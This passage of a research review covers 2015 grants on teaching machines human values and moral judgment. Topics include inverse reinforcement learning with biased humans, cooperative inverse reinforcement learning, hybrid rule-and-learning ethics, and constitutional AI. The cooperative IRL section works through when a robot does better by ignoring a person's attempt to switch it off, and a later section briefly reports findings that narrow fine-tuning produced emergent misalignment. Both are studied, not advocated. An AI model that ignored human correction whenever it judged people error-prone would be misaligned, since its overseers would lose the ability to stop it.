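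Glazier and colleagues tested this by inferring penalties from 50 demonstrations in one grid, then moving the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden places. An agent that began with the old penalties learned faster in the new grid than one that started without them, and ended with a higher reward. They repeated the test with 50 random grids. But both agents received 50 new demonstrations in each new grid, so the experiment mainly shows that old examples can supplement new ones. A harder test would withhold the new demonstrations and count how often the agent broke the limits.

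Such an agent could fail even if it had recognised a limit. Suppose a demonstrator accepts 8 points of extra travel to avoid a blue square. This shows that the penalty for crossing the square is more than 8 points, but not whether it is 50 or 500. In a new grid where the detour adds 60 points, an agent that estimates the penalty at 50 will cross the square, while one that estimates it at 500 will go round. Demonstrations with detours of many lengths would narrow the range, but only up to the longest detour a demonstrator had reason to take.

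Other limits have no effect on the demonstrations. Glazier and colleagues gave the example of forbidden squares in a corner that no sensible route goes near. The method looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations, so it will not find these. In 2021 the team counted such missed constraints and reported that they became rarer with more demonstrations. In 2022 it dropped the count as misleading and reported only false alarms, meaning inferred constraints that did not exist.

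That choice is reasonable for judging how well a method explains its examples, since no method can infer a limit the examples contain no evidence of. For safety, though, the missed limits matter more than false alarms, which only make the agent take a detour. A missed limit can cause harm once a new goal leads the agent to where that limit applies.

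## Other grants in the round on moral learning and planning

Owain Evans of Oxford received his grant to study how a machine could learn people's values despite mistakes they make repeatedly, such as eating too much or putting off work. A machine that watches people do these things may conclude that they want to. Such mistakes are less random than those of the computer player that demonstrated Pac-Man, which imitated human error by making occasional random moves. Daniel Weld, Kaj Sotala and Stuart Russell also received grants to bring norms or values into machines. Of the four, only Weld and Sotala proposed to work on specifically moral content.

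### Why perfect planning is the wrong assumption

The usual versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people plan perfectly apart from random slips. Evans's project summary, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), points out that people often plan routes worse than Google Maps does. A driver on a slow road may not know a faster one, but an algorithm that treats her as a perfect planner will infer that she likes the slow road.

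*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. An algorithm can correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what he values. Watching him for longer makes the error worse, because the algorithm takes every cigarette as more evidence that he wants to be a smoker.

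Evans and colleagues therefore gave their model of a person three kinds of imperfection. One is false belief. The person assigns probabilities to facts, such as whether a shop is open, and updates them when she gets new evidence.

Another is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience in which a reward of size *U* that is *d* steps away counts as

U / (1 + kd),

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. If *k* is 1 per day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes her mind and takes the $100.

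The last is noise, modeled by making the probability of an action proportional to e^(α × expected utility). The person acts at random when α is zero, and almost always takes the action that looks best to her when α is large.

The algorithm calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise. It then uses Bayes' rule to find how probable each combination is, given those actions. It can thus infer a person's preferences and mistakes together.

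### The restaurant example

In the paper's main example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop near the end of it. An identical doughnut shop was slightly closer to where she started.

Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 to her, a meal at the café is worth 18, and *k* is 1 per step. The table uses made-up distances to show how the options look to her at the start and when she is one step from the doughnut shop.

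| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 6 | 1.43 | |
| Doughnut shop on the route | 7 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Café by the short route | 9 | 1.80 | 4.50 |
| Café by a longer route | 11 | 1.50 | |

Alice heads for the café because it looks best to her at the start, but at the shop door she prefers the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call her "naive" because she plans as if her future self will rank the options as she does now. Beth has the same preferences but is "sophisticated", meaning she predicts her own change of mind. She knows she would end up with doughnuts if she took the short route, and they are worth only 1.25 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route and reaches the café.

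An algorithm that assumes perfect planning can explain Alice's walk only as noise, because she should have gone to the nearer shop if she wanted doughnuts and kept walking if she wanted the café. In the richer model, with *k* = 1 and little noise, her setting out for the café implies that it is worth more than 1.43 times as much to her as doughnuts, and her turning aside implies that it is worth less than twice as much. The model therefore infers that she prefers the café, although she ate doughnuts.

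Beth's detour also has several possible explanations. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

### How the model compared with human judgments

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw two trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's route, and avoidance of temptation as the most plausible for Beth's. In another, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned ordinary preferences and false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop, more often than temptation. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the participants'.

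The third experiment is the most directly relevant to preferences. Fifty people saw someone eat doughnuts on two trips and take the long way to the café on another. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the participants, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

If each person gave one answer, that is a majority of only 27 to 23. The paper reports a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual margin for 50 answers is about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that many people consider more than how often someone chooses something, since otherwise nearly everyone would have answered doughnuts.

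The experiments fell short of the plan in one respect. Evans had promised to test his algorithms on real-world data and compare their inferences with people's judgments about their own preferences. The participants instead judged the preferences of a figure on a map, so there was no first-hand account to check their answers against. The paper listed more realistic settings and a better standard than other people's guesses as the next priorities.

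The paper acknowledges the FLI grant. Kumar lists a companion paper from the same autumn, which also covered people who look only a few steps ahead or estimate a plan's value by sampling. That paper showed that an algorithm that assumes perfect planning can make arbitrarily large errors in such cases. Evans's team also wrote a free online textbook, *agentmodels.org*, partly to draw programmers into AI safety.

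### Telling a bias from a value

In the restaurant model, impatience counts as a flaw and the café as what Alice really wants. Someone else might say that she values spontaneity and that her plan was the mistake. Evans raised this problem in an interview with Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. He asked whether a person who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute party invitation is acting on a bias or values living for the moment. He thought that behaviour alone often could not settle such questions, and said of the project that "one of our results in a sense is realizing that this is very difficult".

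More data about behaviour would not remove the difficulty, because both accounts can predict the same choices. A designer has to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes should take priority, or ask that person. By then, Evans and his co-author Andreas Stuhlmüller had begun to study a different approach, in which people use AI systems to think through a decision in small steps they can follow.

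### From preferences to the behaviour of language models

Evans stayed in AI safety. According to his curriculum vitae (Evans, 2020), he was a postdoctoral researcher from 2015 to 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was concerned with advanced AI, and then held a research post there on machine learning for AI safety. In 2019 he was also a visiting scholar at Russell's centre in Berkeley (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2023).

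His first projects after the restaurant paper were closely related to the grant. They included a 2017 paper on human intervention to keep reinforcement learning safe and a 2018 report on predicting the judgments people reach after careful thought. From 2021 he turned to language models. With Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton he built TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The larger models of the time did worse than the smaller ones. The smoker example raises a similar problem, since a system that learns from what people do or write can also learn their errors.

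Evans's more recent work is about the unintended things that models learn from training. His home page summarises a 2025 paper on "emergent misalignment", in which his team trained models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, and found that some of them also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Another 2025 paper reported that one model can pass traits to another through data that appears to contain only numbers. By then he was director of Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, and was recruiting researchers for a programme starting in January 2026. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he has mentored more than 30 junior researchers. Few investigators in the round probably have stronger ties to AI safety, though inferring human preferences is no longer his main subject.

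### Weld's norms for planners

Evans wanted machines to learn what people want, whereas Weld took a machine's goal as given. A planning algorithm searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, but it does not distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones. In the grant abstract, Weld therefore promised social norms that "we can trust the agent will not knowingly violate".

The word "knowingly" makes the promise more realistic but also weaker. Suppose a delivery robot has a norm against blocking emergency exits. To follow it, the robot has to connect the words "emergency exit" with what its cameras detect, which Weld's abstract calls vocabulary grounding, and predict where its trolley will end up. If the robot mistakes an unmarked exit for a cupboard and parks in front of it, it has blocked an exit without knowingly violating the norm.

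By October 2016 Weld was concentrating on errors of this kind. In *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*, an interview with Kumar (2016), he discussed "unknown unknowns", cases in which a system is highly confident but wrong. A program trained only on brown and black dogs may classify a white dog as something else with high confidence, and so not ask for help. Weld's team was developing ways to find such blind spots, and he wanted machines to explain their decisions so that people could correct their reasoning. He also suggested that a machine should ask for approval before carrying out an unusual plan. That could prevent some harms that no norm covers, but the robot at the unmarked exit would not ask, because what it is doing is quite ordinary.

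Kumar lists only one publication for the grant, an opinion article on the news site GeekWire titled "The real threat of artificial intelligence". The list dates from about a year into the project, so it would not include later papers. FLI's page for the grant, published in 2023, lists no publications. Nothing in FLI's records indicates that Weld's team built a planner with ethical norms. Weld's interest had moved to explanation, which he called "the key problem to solve" in AI safety.

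According to the Future of Life Institute, the investigator on another project in the round planned to spend a year studying AI agents that police other agents and report unusual behaviour, perhaps after setting traps for them. The project summary starts from doubt about which moral system is best. Police agents do not resolve that doubt, because someone still has to tell them what counts as misconduct.

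### Sotala's moral concepts

Kaj Sotala was interested in concepts such as well-being and rights, which have no agreed definition. In a paper that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) announced before the grant, he had argued that the human brain may form concepts by a fairly small set of rules. If so, a machine following similar rules might arrive at similar concepts. He planned to use his small grant to review the research and to test whether deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could learn the concepts people use to define moral values.

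In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, which acknowledges the grant, Sotala (2016) argued that a list of someone's preferences is a poor definition of her values because it leaves out the reasons behind them. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. A machine given only the landowners' old preference would have decided in their favour. It would need their reasons for wanting to control the air to work out that they lost little of what they cared about.

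Preferences also hide conflicts within a person. In one psychological test, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know they will get the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway, but it would be odd to conclude that they prefer two treats to five.

Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. The good or bad feeling attached to a concept would show roughly how much she values it. A machine could learn what a person finds rewarding, map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how she would rank new situations. Before acting, it would check whether her present values approve of the action. For example, it must not alter her brain to make her easier to please if she would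 object to that.

The theory puts moral disapproval in the same system as hunger and pain. Sotala drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgments usually start as quick intuitions, and treated these intuitions as another source of reward. This may be right as psychology, but it leaves out a difference between moral disapproval and other feelings. If a person finds both a food and an injustice disgusting, only the injustice gives her a reason to criticise other people, and she can't tell that from how strong each feeling is.

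Sotala also acknowledged that his theory was not yet specific enough to make new predictions and did not fully explain why people act against their own considered wishes. It also left out accounts of moral judgment that give a larger role to unemotional reasoning, including that of Joshua Greene, a member of Rossi's team. The paper contains no experiment with deep learning, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists no publications. By then Sotala was at the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering. The idea has since appeared in *Concept Alignment*, by Rane, Bruna and colleagues, which argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

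### Russell's value alignment

Russell's "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning" was the largest of these grants, at $342,727. Metareasoning means reasoning about how to reason, such as deciding how long to think before acting. Evans's concern about human limits also appears in the summary in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016). For example, a machine should not take people's failure to cure cancer as evidence that they don't care about it.

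The best-known result was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn this from what she does. In their example, she values *p* paperclips and *q* staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, and the robot does not know θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips, and a robot that started with no leaning either way will conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. She can teach the robot more by making one of each, though these are worth 0.04 less than two paperclips. The robot then learns that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, for a total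 of 51.

The robot does not adopt her desires as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for her but does not want any itself. Its uncertainty also gives it a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it will leave her worse off by 20. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. If it announces the plan first and she stops it whenever it would be harmful, the average rises to 8. But if she makes the wrong decision more than a third of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. A robot that has a wrong model of human error may therefore misjudge when to accept correction.

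This method isn't specific to morality. The reward can be for paperclips, and the robot serves the person whether or not her aims are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the method as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, and were concerned with powerful systems that pursue the wrong objective. The method addresses an AI alignment problem, how a machine can learn what someone wants and serve it, whereas the Duke and Padova teams asked which considerations should limit a decision, including ones the user might prefer to ignore. None of the research papers Kumar lists for the grant appears to be about moral judgment, although Russell wrote an article for *Time* in 2015 predicting that moral philosophy would become part of the tech industry.

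New funding and a new research center strengthened the connection with alignment. In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, mainly with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy (Conn 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*), about 16 times the FLI grant. Research on the method continued there. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues 2018) presented a much faster way to solve the game and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. But the problem Evans studied is still open. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues 2026), which Russell co-wrote, considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. It gives guarantees for some ways of inferring their preferences and proves that in other cases no guarantee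 is possible.

### Wanting something and judging it right

Evans and Russell tried to learn what a person wants, whereas the Duke team asked people what ought to happen to others. What a person wants can differ from what that same person thinks is right. Suppose Anna and Ben each find a wallet with $100 in it. Anna returns hers and Ben keeps his, but in a survey both say that keeping a wallet is wrong. A model of their choices would show opposite preferences, even though their moral judgments are the same.

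Let *s* be what a person gains for herself by keeping the wallet, *m* how wrong she thinks it is, and *w* how much she cares about acting rightly. She keeps it if

s − wm > 0.

Her choice shows whether this difference is positive, but it does not reveal *m* by itself. Ben may agree with Anna about how wrong it is to keep the wallet but care less about it. If his *w* is zero, we cannot infer his moral views from his choices.

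Better models of human error do not close this gap. Ben may have planned carefully, known all the facts and felt no regret. If a machine removes every bias from its estimate of his preferences, it will correctly infer that he likes to keep wallets. Evans called his project "Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'", but the "ought" in the restaurant example is about what Alice would choose if she planned well for herself, not what she owes to anyone else.

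Preferences can include moral concerns, since many people want to treat others fairly, and Anna's choice is some evidence of her principles. But people also make moral judgments about situations in which they have no choice to make. Anna may think a hospital should not favour rich patients, but she will never run a hospital, so a machine could not learn this from her choices and would have to ask her.

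Asking people for their moral judgments also has limits. People may state principles they would abandon under pressure, and the kidney studies found that their judgments can change from one day to the next. A household robot also couldn't learn from a survey of moral judgments how its owner likes her coffee, and the survey wouldn't give it a reason to let her switch it off.

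## Combining stated principles with learned judgments

Surveys and stated principles fail in different ways, so the Duke and Padova teams both planned to combine them. Both teams cite *Moral Machines* (2008), a book by Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who led another project in the round. Conitzer and colleagues cited its distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches in slides presenting their two methods, game theory and machine learning. Allen and Wallach had already named hybrids as a third option in a 2005 article with Iva Smit.

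### What each approach lacks

According to the account of Wallach and Allen in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a top-down approach assumes that people can state ethical principles, that programmers can express them in code, and that following them amounts to acting ethically. In the discussion section of the kidney paper, Freedman and colleagues gave reasons to doubt all three assumptions. Ethicists support many different theories, so a designer can hardly justify choosing one for everybody. The theories are too vague to program, and they conflict in real decisions. An innocuous-sounding rule can also lead to disaster, since a computer told to minimise harm might calculate that killing all humans would minimise it in the long run.

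Designers can deal with some conflicts between principles by ranking them. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes agents called Ethicaa, which hold several ethical principles and a priority order among them. But someone has to fix the order in advance, and the paper lists a lack of adaptability among the drawbacks of top-down designs.

A bottom-up approach needs enough varied examples to teach the principles behind people's judgments. Otherwise the program may learn surface features that predict judgments only in the training data. Suppose every heavy drinker in a set of kidney cases is also old. A program can match all the answers without learning whether people objected to the drinking or the age, so it may misjudge a young drinker. Freedman and colleagues also thought that if nobody can interpret what a system has learned, it is difficult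 or impossible to justify its controversial decisions or check that it works properly.

In a hybrid design, principles are supposed to supply reasons that people can understand, while learning handles the complicated facts of particular cases. This is a good reason to try the combination, but it doesn't guarantee that each part will correct the other's mistakes. In the kidney study, for example, the researchers left out features that most people considered irrelevant. That wouldn't have removed a prejudice against drinkers, because people considered drinking relevant.

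### Features at Duke, rules at Padova

The Duke team had described its learning method at a workshop as bottom-up, although it looked to moral psychology and philosophy for the features. By 2020 Freedman and colleagues were calling the kidney study a hybrid. They said the study introduced "some minimal theory", a list of morally relevant features, and took the list from the public to make it less arbitrary. They thought the design was best suited to narrow domains where it is clear which features matter.

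The kidney algorithm also follows a stated principle that the learned weights may only break ties. The researchers' account of the hybrid does not mention this principle, though it is arguably the most important moral decision in the algorithm. The researchers made that decision without a vote by the participants.

Rossi's team proposed to start from rules. Greene and colleagues considered the three main moral theories and found a drawback in each. Deontological rules are easy to implement but may be rigid. Consequentialist calculations are complex and may be faulty. Virtue is opaque, and nobody knows what criterion to use to train it. They suggested that a system could begin with simple rules about actions and simple cost-benefit calculations. With training, it could then add more complex rules or learn when its calculations are reliable. The rules would narrow the possible responses from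 the start, so the system would not need impossibly large calculations or a lifelong moral education.

The two teams knew of each other's work. The Duke slides refer to Rossi on what to do when people disagree, and the kidney paper cites the proposal by Greene and colleagues. Their designs differ in what the machine learns. At Duke, people name the relevant features and the program learns how much each one counts, while in the Padova plan people write the rules and the machine learns when something else should take over. Only the Duke team built and tested its design.

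### The brain and the judge

One of Greene and colleagues' two arguments for their version comes from Greene's research on the brain. Suppose a person can save five lives only by pushing someone off a footbridge. A simple rule against killing forbids the push, but a simple instruction to save the most lives requires it. Most people feel some conflict but side with the rule. According to the paper, the rule-like response depends on the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the cost-benefit response depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in deliberate thought. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex then seems to support a higher-order judgment about which response to trust. The team called this "a kind of wisdom" and suggested building the same hierarchy into a machine or spreading it across several agents.

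This describes how people decide but doesn't show that they decide well. The higher-order judgment could be wise, or it could just follow whichever response is stronger. The team's own complaint about virtue also applies to the comparison with wisdom. If nobody knows by what criterion to train a virtuous machine, the same problem arises in training the part that is supposed to supply the virtue.

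The paper's other argument comes from Aristotle's discussion of justice and equity. Much of common-sense morality can be written as rules, such as keeping promises and helping people in need, and the law shows that this can work. But a rule sometimes produces an unacceptable result, or does not cover a case because the people who wrote it did not foresee the circumstances. A good judge therefore needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement the rule with independent judgment.

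*When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both failures with an old example from legal philosophy. A park bans vehicles to keep visitors safe and undisturbed. Read literally, the ban keeps out an ambulance. It may also let in drones, which are not exactly vehicles but can be just as dangerous and disruptive. A judge who knows the ban's purpose can easily handle both cases, but a machine that has only the text cannot tell that either result is wrong.

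The two arguments support different machine designs. In the account of the brain, rule and calculation compete in every case, and a separate process settles the conflict. In Aristotle's account, the rule governs unless it fails or doesn't cover the case. A machine of the first kind would reconsider its rule against killing every time a killing looked useful, whereas one of the second kind would first need evidence that the rule had failed. Greene and colleagues offered the hierarchy as only one example of a strategy and listed clarifying equity as a research topic.

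### When the rule and the judgment disagree

Neither team worked out a general way to resolve conflicts between principles and learned judgments. Suppose a hospital robot has a rule never to open the medicine cabinet without a nurse's code, and a model trained on survey answers that predicts whether people would approve of an exception. One night no nurse responds. A diabetic patient whose blood sugar is dangerously low asks for glucose tablets, and the model predicts that 85% of people would approve. Later, a patient in severe pain asks for a strong painkiller. This patient has already had a full dose, but the model predicts 80% approval because the survey questions didn't cover that possibility.

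| Who decides | Glucose | Painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| The rule always wins | Cabinet stays shut, and the patient may lose consciousness | Cabinet stays shut, and the patient waits in pain |
| Learned judgment may override the rule | Robot opens it, and the patient recovers | Robot opens it, and the patient overdoses |
| A third process weighs the possible mistakes | Robot opens it | Cabinet stays shut |

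The third process might compare the harm of wrongly refusing, *R*, with the harm of wrongly opening, *W*. If *p* is the probability that opening the cabinet is right, the robot opens it when

p × R > (1 − p) × W.

For the glucose, let *R* be 50 and *W* be 1. If *p* is 0.85, *pR* is 42.5 and (1 − *p*)*W* is 0.15, so the robot opens the cabinet. For the painkiller, let *R* be 5 and *W* be 100. If *p* is 0.8, *pR* is 4 and (1 − *p*)*W* is 20, so the robot leaves the cabinet shut.

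The third process does best here because the example supplies it with suitable numbers. The 80% is a prediction of how many people would approve, but the calculation treats it as the probability that they are right. Someone also has to estimate the harms. The bigger problem is that the formula is itself a cost-benefit calculation, so it settles a conflict between two methods by using one of them. The designers could replace it with a written rule about when to make exceptions, or train the third process on examples of good exceptions. Each option would keep the weakness of its method, since the rule could misfire and the trained process might fail on an exception unlike its examples.

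The kidney algorithm avoids the problem by using the principle to fix the number of transplants and the learned weights to choose among the sets of transplants of that size. This works because the principle leaves many ties, whereas a rule such as "never open the cabinet" leaves none for learned weights to break.

Collecting more people's opinions does not make the choice of arbiter a technical matter either. Baum and Slavkovik argue that how a designer combines moral considerations is itself a moral decision. They imagine a program that must decide whether to censor a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Suppose it gives censorship 3 "moral points" and leaving the picture up 4. If every option with a positive score is permissible, the program may do either, although it should prefer to leave the picture up. If preserving history takes priority, censorship is forbidden,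 even though the facts about the photograph are the same.

Other researchers accept that agents will sometimes have to break rules. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes an "essential tension" in the design of responsible agents, which must respect norms but depart from them when blind obedience would make things worse. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the agent reason about whether to obey, while a separate system monitors what it does, identifies the kind of disobedience and chooses a response. The system penalizes some disobedience but also records it as a sign that the rule may need reform, while trolls only get the penalty. Hospital staff could use the glucose case to rewrite the rule, but the review happens after the act, so it would come too late to help the patient with the painkiller.

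### Jumping the queue

Rossi and several of her co-authors came closest to testing these ideas in the study by Awad and colleagues of when people think it is acceptable to jump a queue. The researchers recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli (12 scenarios), a single bathroom (7) or airport security (6), and said yes or no to each request to go first. At the deli, for instance, one customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one simply wants a sandwich.

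Participants also estimated how much better or worse off the queue-jumper and the people waiting would be, on a scale from −50 to +50. Awad and colleagues then asked what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, to measure universalisation, a kind of moral reasoning in which people ask whether they could allow everyone to do the same. The researchers suspected that people follow the rule by fast, automatic thinking and decide when to break it by slower thinking about outcomes or about what everyone could agree to.

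Approval varied by degrees across scenarios. If people had applied a rule against queue-jumping, they would have rejected every request. A refined rule that lets someone go first if he does not want the main service did not explain the pattern either. Of all the estimates, answers to the question about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the verdicts. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable influence, which suggests that participants thought mainly about the burden on others.

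In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a preprint of the study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) concluded that people also sometimes treat the rule as inviolable. As part of their evidence that the setting directly affects verdicts, they reported that verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom. But the comparison used a different set of four reasons for each location. A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours has a weaker case than a diabetic who needs sugar, wherever they are standing. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for paired answers, although different people judged the different locations. They did not measure whether anyone was thinking fast or slowly, so those labels come from the theory.

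To model the verdicts, the team added variables for the situation and for people's estimates to the CP-nets from its earlier work. In the resulting "SEP-net" (scenario, evaluation and preference), an arrow directly from the situation to the verdict represents fast, rule-like judgment, and a path through the estimates represents slow judgment. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the study, compares two versions of the model with standard machine-learning methods. The F1 score in the table combines the share of predicted approvals that were correct with the share of real approvals that the model found.

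| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with a table of estimates | 78.7% | 0.733 | 0.02 seconds |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 78.7% | 0.731 | 0.11 seconds |
| SEP-net with learned estimates | 78.3% | 0.722 | 0.26 seconds |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 0.712 | 0.30 seconds |
| Vorace (a group of neural networks) | 71.7% | 0.662 | 182 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 71.2% | 0.649 | 6.2 seconds |

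According to the summary's abstract, the team's model "outperforms standard machine learning methods". In accuracy it ties with XGBoost, as the team acknowledges in the text, and its F1 score is only 0.002 higher. Its clear advantage is that it trains about five times faster. The reported figures imply that about 42% of the answers were yes, so a program that always answered no would have been right about 58% of the time. A baseline that gave the most common answer for each scenario would be harder to beat, but the table does not include one.

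The test provides little evidence about unforeseen exceptions, the cases for which Aristotle's judge needs equity. Awad and colleagues had objected that a bottom-up system goes wrong when an exception differs greatly from anything in its training data. But they seem to have divided the answers at random between training and testing, so the same 25 scenarios appeared in both. A stricter test would leave some reasons for jumping the queue out of the training data and then test the model on them. The model also has no separate arbiter. It looks up the most common verdict for each combination of circumstances and estimates, so it reproduces the balance people struck between rule and exception without showing how to strike it.

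According to the preprint, the work describes what people think is right or wrong and takes no position on what is right or wrong. The acknowledgments in the 2025 summary list the US National Science Foundation but not FLI. Participants took part two years after FLI's end date for multi-year grants, so this is follow-on work.

Other researchers soon used the material to examine language models. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) takes its queue scenarios from Awad and colleagues, adds up to four locations, including a classroom, and reports answers from 403 people. The scenarios differ in how long the delay would be, how badly the person needs to go first, and whether going first would defeat the purpose of the queue.

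### Delphi and its critics

The Duke kidney survey covered one narrow kind of decision. Delphi, a language model released in 2021, learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives its size as 1.7 million annotations. Delphi could respond to everyday acts described in ordinary English, so nobody had to list features first.

Delphi's developers did not think learning would be enough. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) warns that a model built on the judgments of online workers is likely to pick up prejudices the workers share. The paper draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethical theory must "work from both ends", with general principles of justice guiding judgments about cases. It favours combining bottom-up learning, to capture the nuances of a situation, with top-down constraints, to reduce bias. The 2015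 teams held a very similar position. But Delphi itself was largely bottom-up, and the paper left open the question of how to use constraints better.

Critics objected to the claim that Delphi only describes moral opinion. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a moral judgment inherently states what ought to be, so a program that issues such judgments cannot be purely descriptive. The critics also noted that Delphi's developers had listed "judge" as the last stage of a machine ethics system. A developer could partly meet the objection by having the program report opinion ("Most of the people we asked would call this wrong") instead of giving a verdict ("This is wrong"). However, this would not help once a machine acts on the prediction, because a kidney exchange that follows public opinion still decides who gets the kidney.

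*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar objection to hybrids. It grants that the mixture proposed by Allen and colleagues has practical advantages for teaching a machine. But it argues that if the machine learns part of its ethics from experience, the designers may confuse what people do or think with what they ought to do, and it denies that the result is genuine ethical reasoning. The same objection could be made to Duke's list of features. The survey shows that many people think behaviour such as drinking should count, but basing a rule about kidneys on that finding requires a further argument.

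The 2019 paper calls for combining observation with ethical principles that come from another source. It differs from the Duke design on what learning may contribute. On the paper's stricter view, a machine may learn whether a patient is likely to survive a transplant, but not whether survival should count for more than waiting time. Defenders of the Duke design can answer that people have to settle the second question somehow, that philosophers have not agreed on it, and that a public survey is at least open to inspection. That is a reason to consult the public, but it does not show that the public's judgments are right.

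### Hybrids for learning agents and language models

Machine ethics has not settled on the hybrid design since 2015. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a 2024 review, found that most early work in the field was top-down, with a few hybrids. In one of these, GenEth, ethics experts judged medical cases and the system learned explicit rules from their input. Work with reinforcement learning has increased since 2020, and the review found no such work that aimed to train agents to follow a specific moral theory. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that this trend is sidelining the philosophical literature. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 survey of AI agents built on language models, instead chooses the top-down approach because stated principles are more transparent and make governance more legitimate.

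Some newer hybrids are connected to Rossi's line of work. *HAVA* (2025) proposes a hybrid for reinforcement learning that weighs an agent's rewards, and it cites the Pac-Man paper on switching between two policies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* gives "resource-rational contractualism" as its example of a hybrid. Such a machine would aim at an ideal of mutual agreement but use quick rules of thumb when working out the ideal answer would take too much computation. Sydney Levine and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the queue study, proposed the idea with colleagues in 2023. These newer hybrids are linked to follow-on work, and only indirectly to the funded 2016 proposal.

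The most widely used method related to the hybrid design is to train language models on written principles as well as human feedback. The AI company Anthropic described one version, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft using a written principle, and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles. These comparisons, together with people's ratings of helpfulness, provide the reward for further training.

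Like the Padova plan, this method starts from principles that people can read and uses learning to apply them to cases the authors did not foresee. It also eases a difficulty that Greene and colleagues thought might not be solved for some time, because a language model can often recognise that a message amounts to a lie without a definition in terms of machine movements. However, a hard constraint in the 2016 proposal would discard a forbidden plan at the moment of decision, whereas a principle used in training only makes a forbidden answer less likely. If the principles favour one answer and people's ratings another, training produces some balance between them, and nobody can tell from reading the finished model how the two were weighed. Baum and Slavkovik warn that moral choices can disappear inside a learned model in this way.

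Constitutional AI developed from earlier work on training language models with human feedback, and no published document appears to trace it to either of the 2015 projects. Where machine ethics papers resemble the 2015 proposals, the resemblance often comes from a common source. The Delphi paper cites Wallach and Allen for the idea of joining the two approaches, and both *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) and the paper by Greene and colleagues list Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* as a reference.

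## What the two main teams did next and whether they stayed in AI safety

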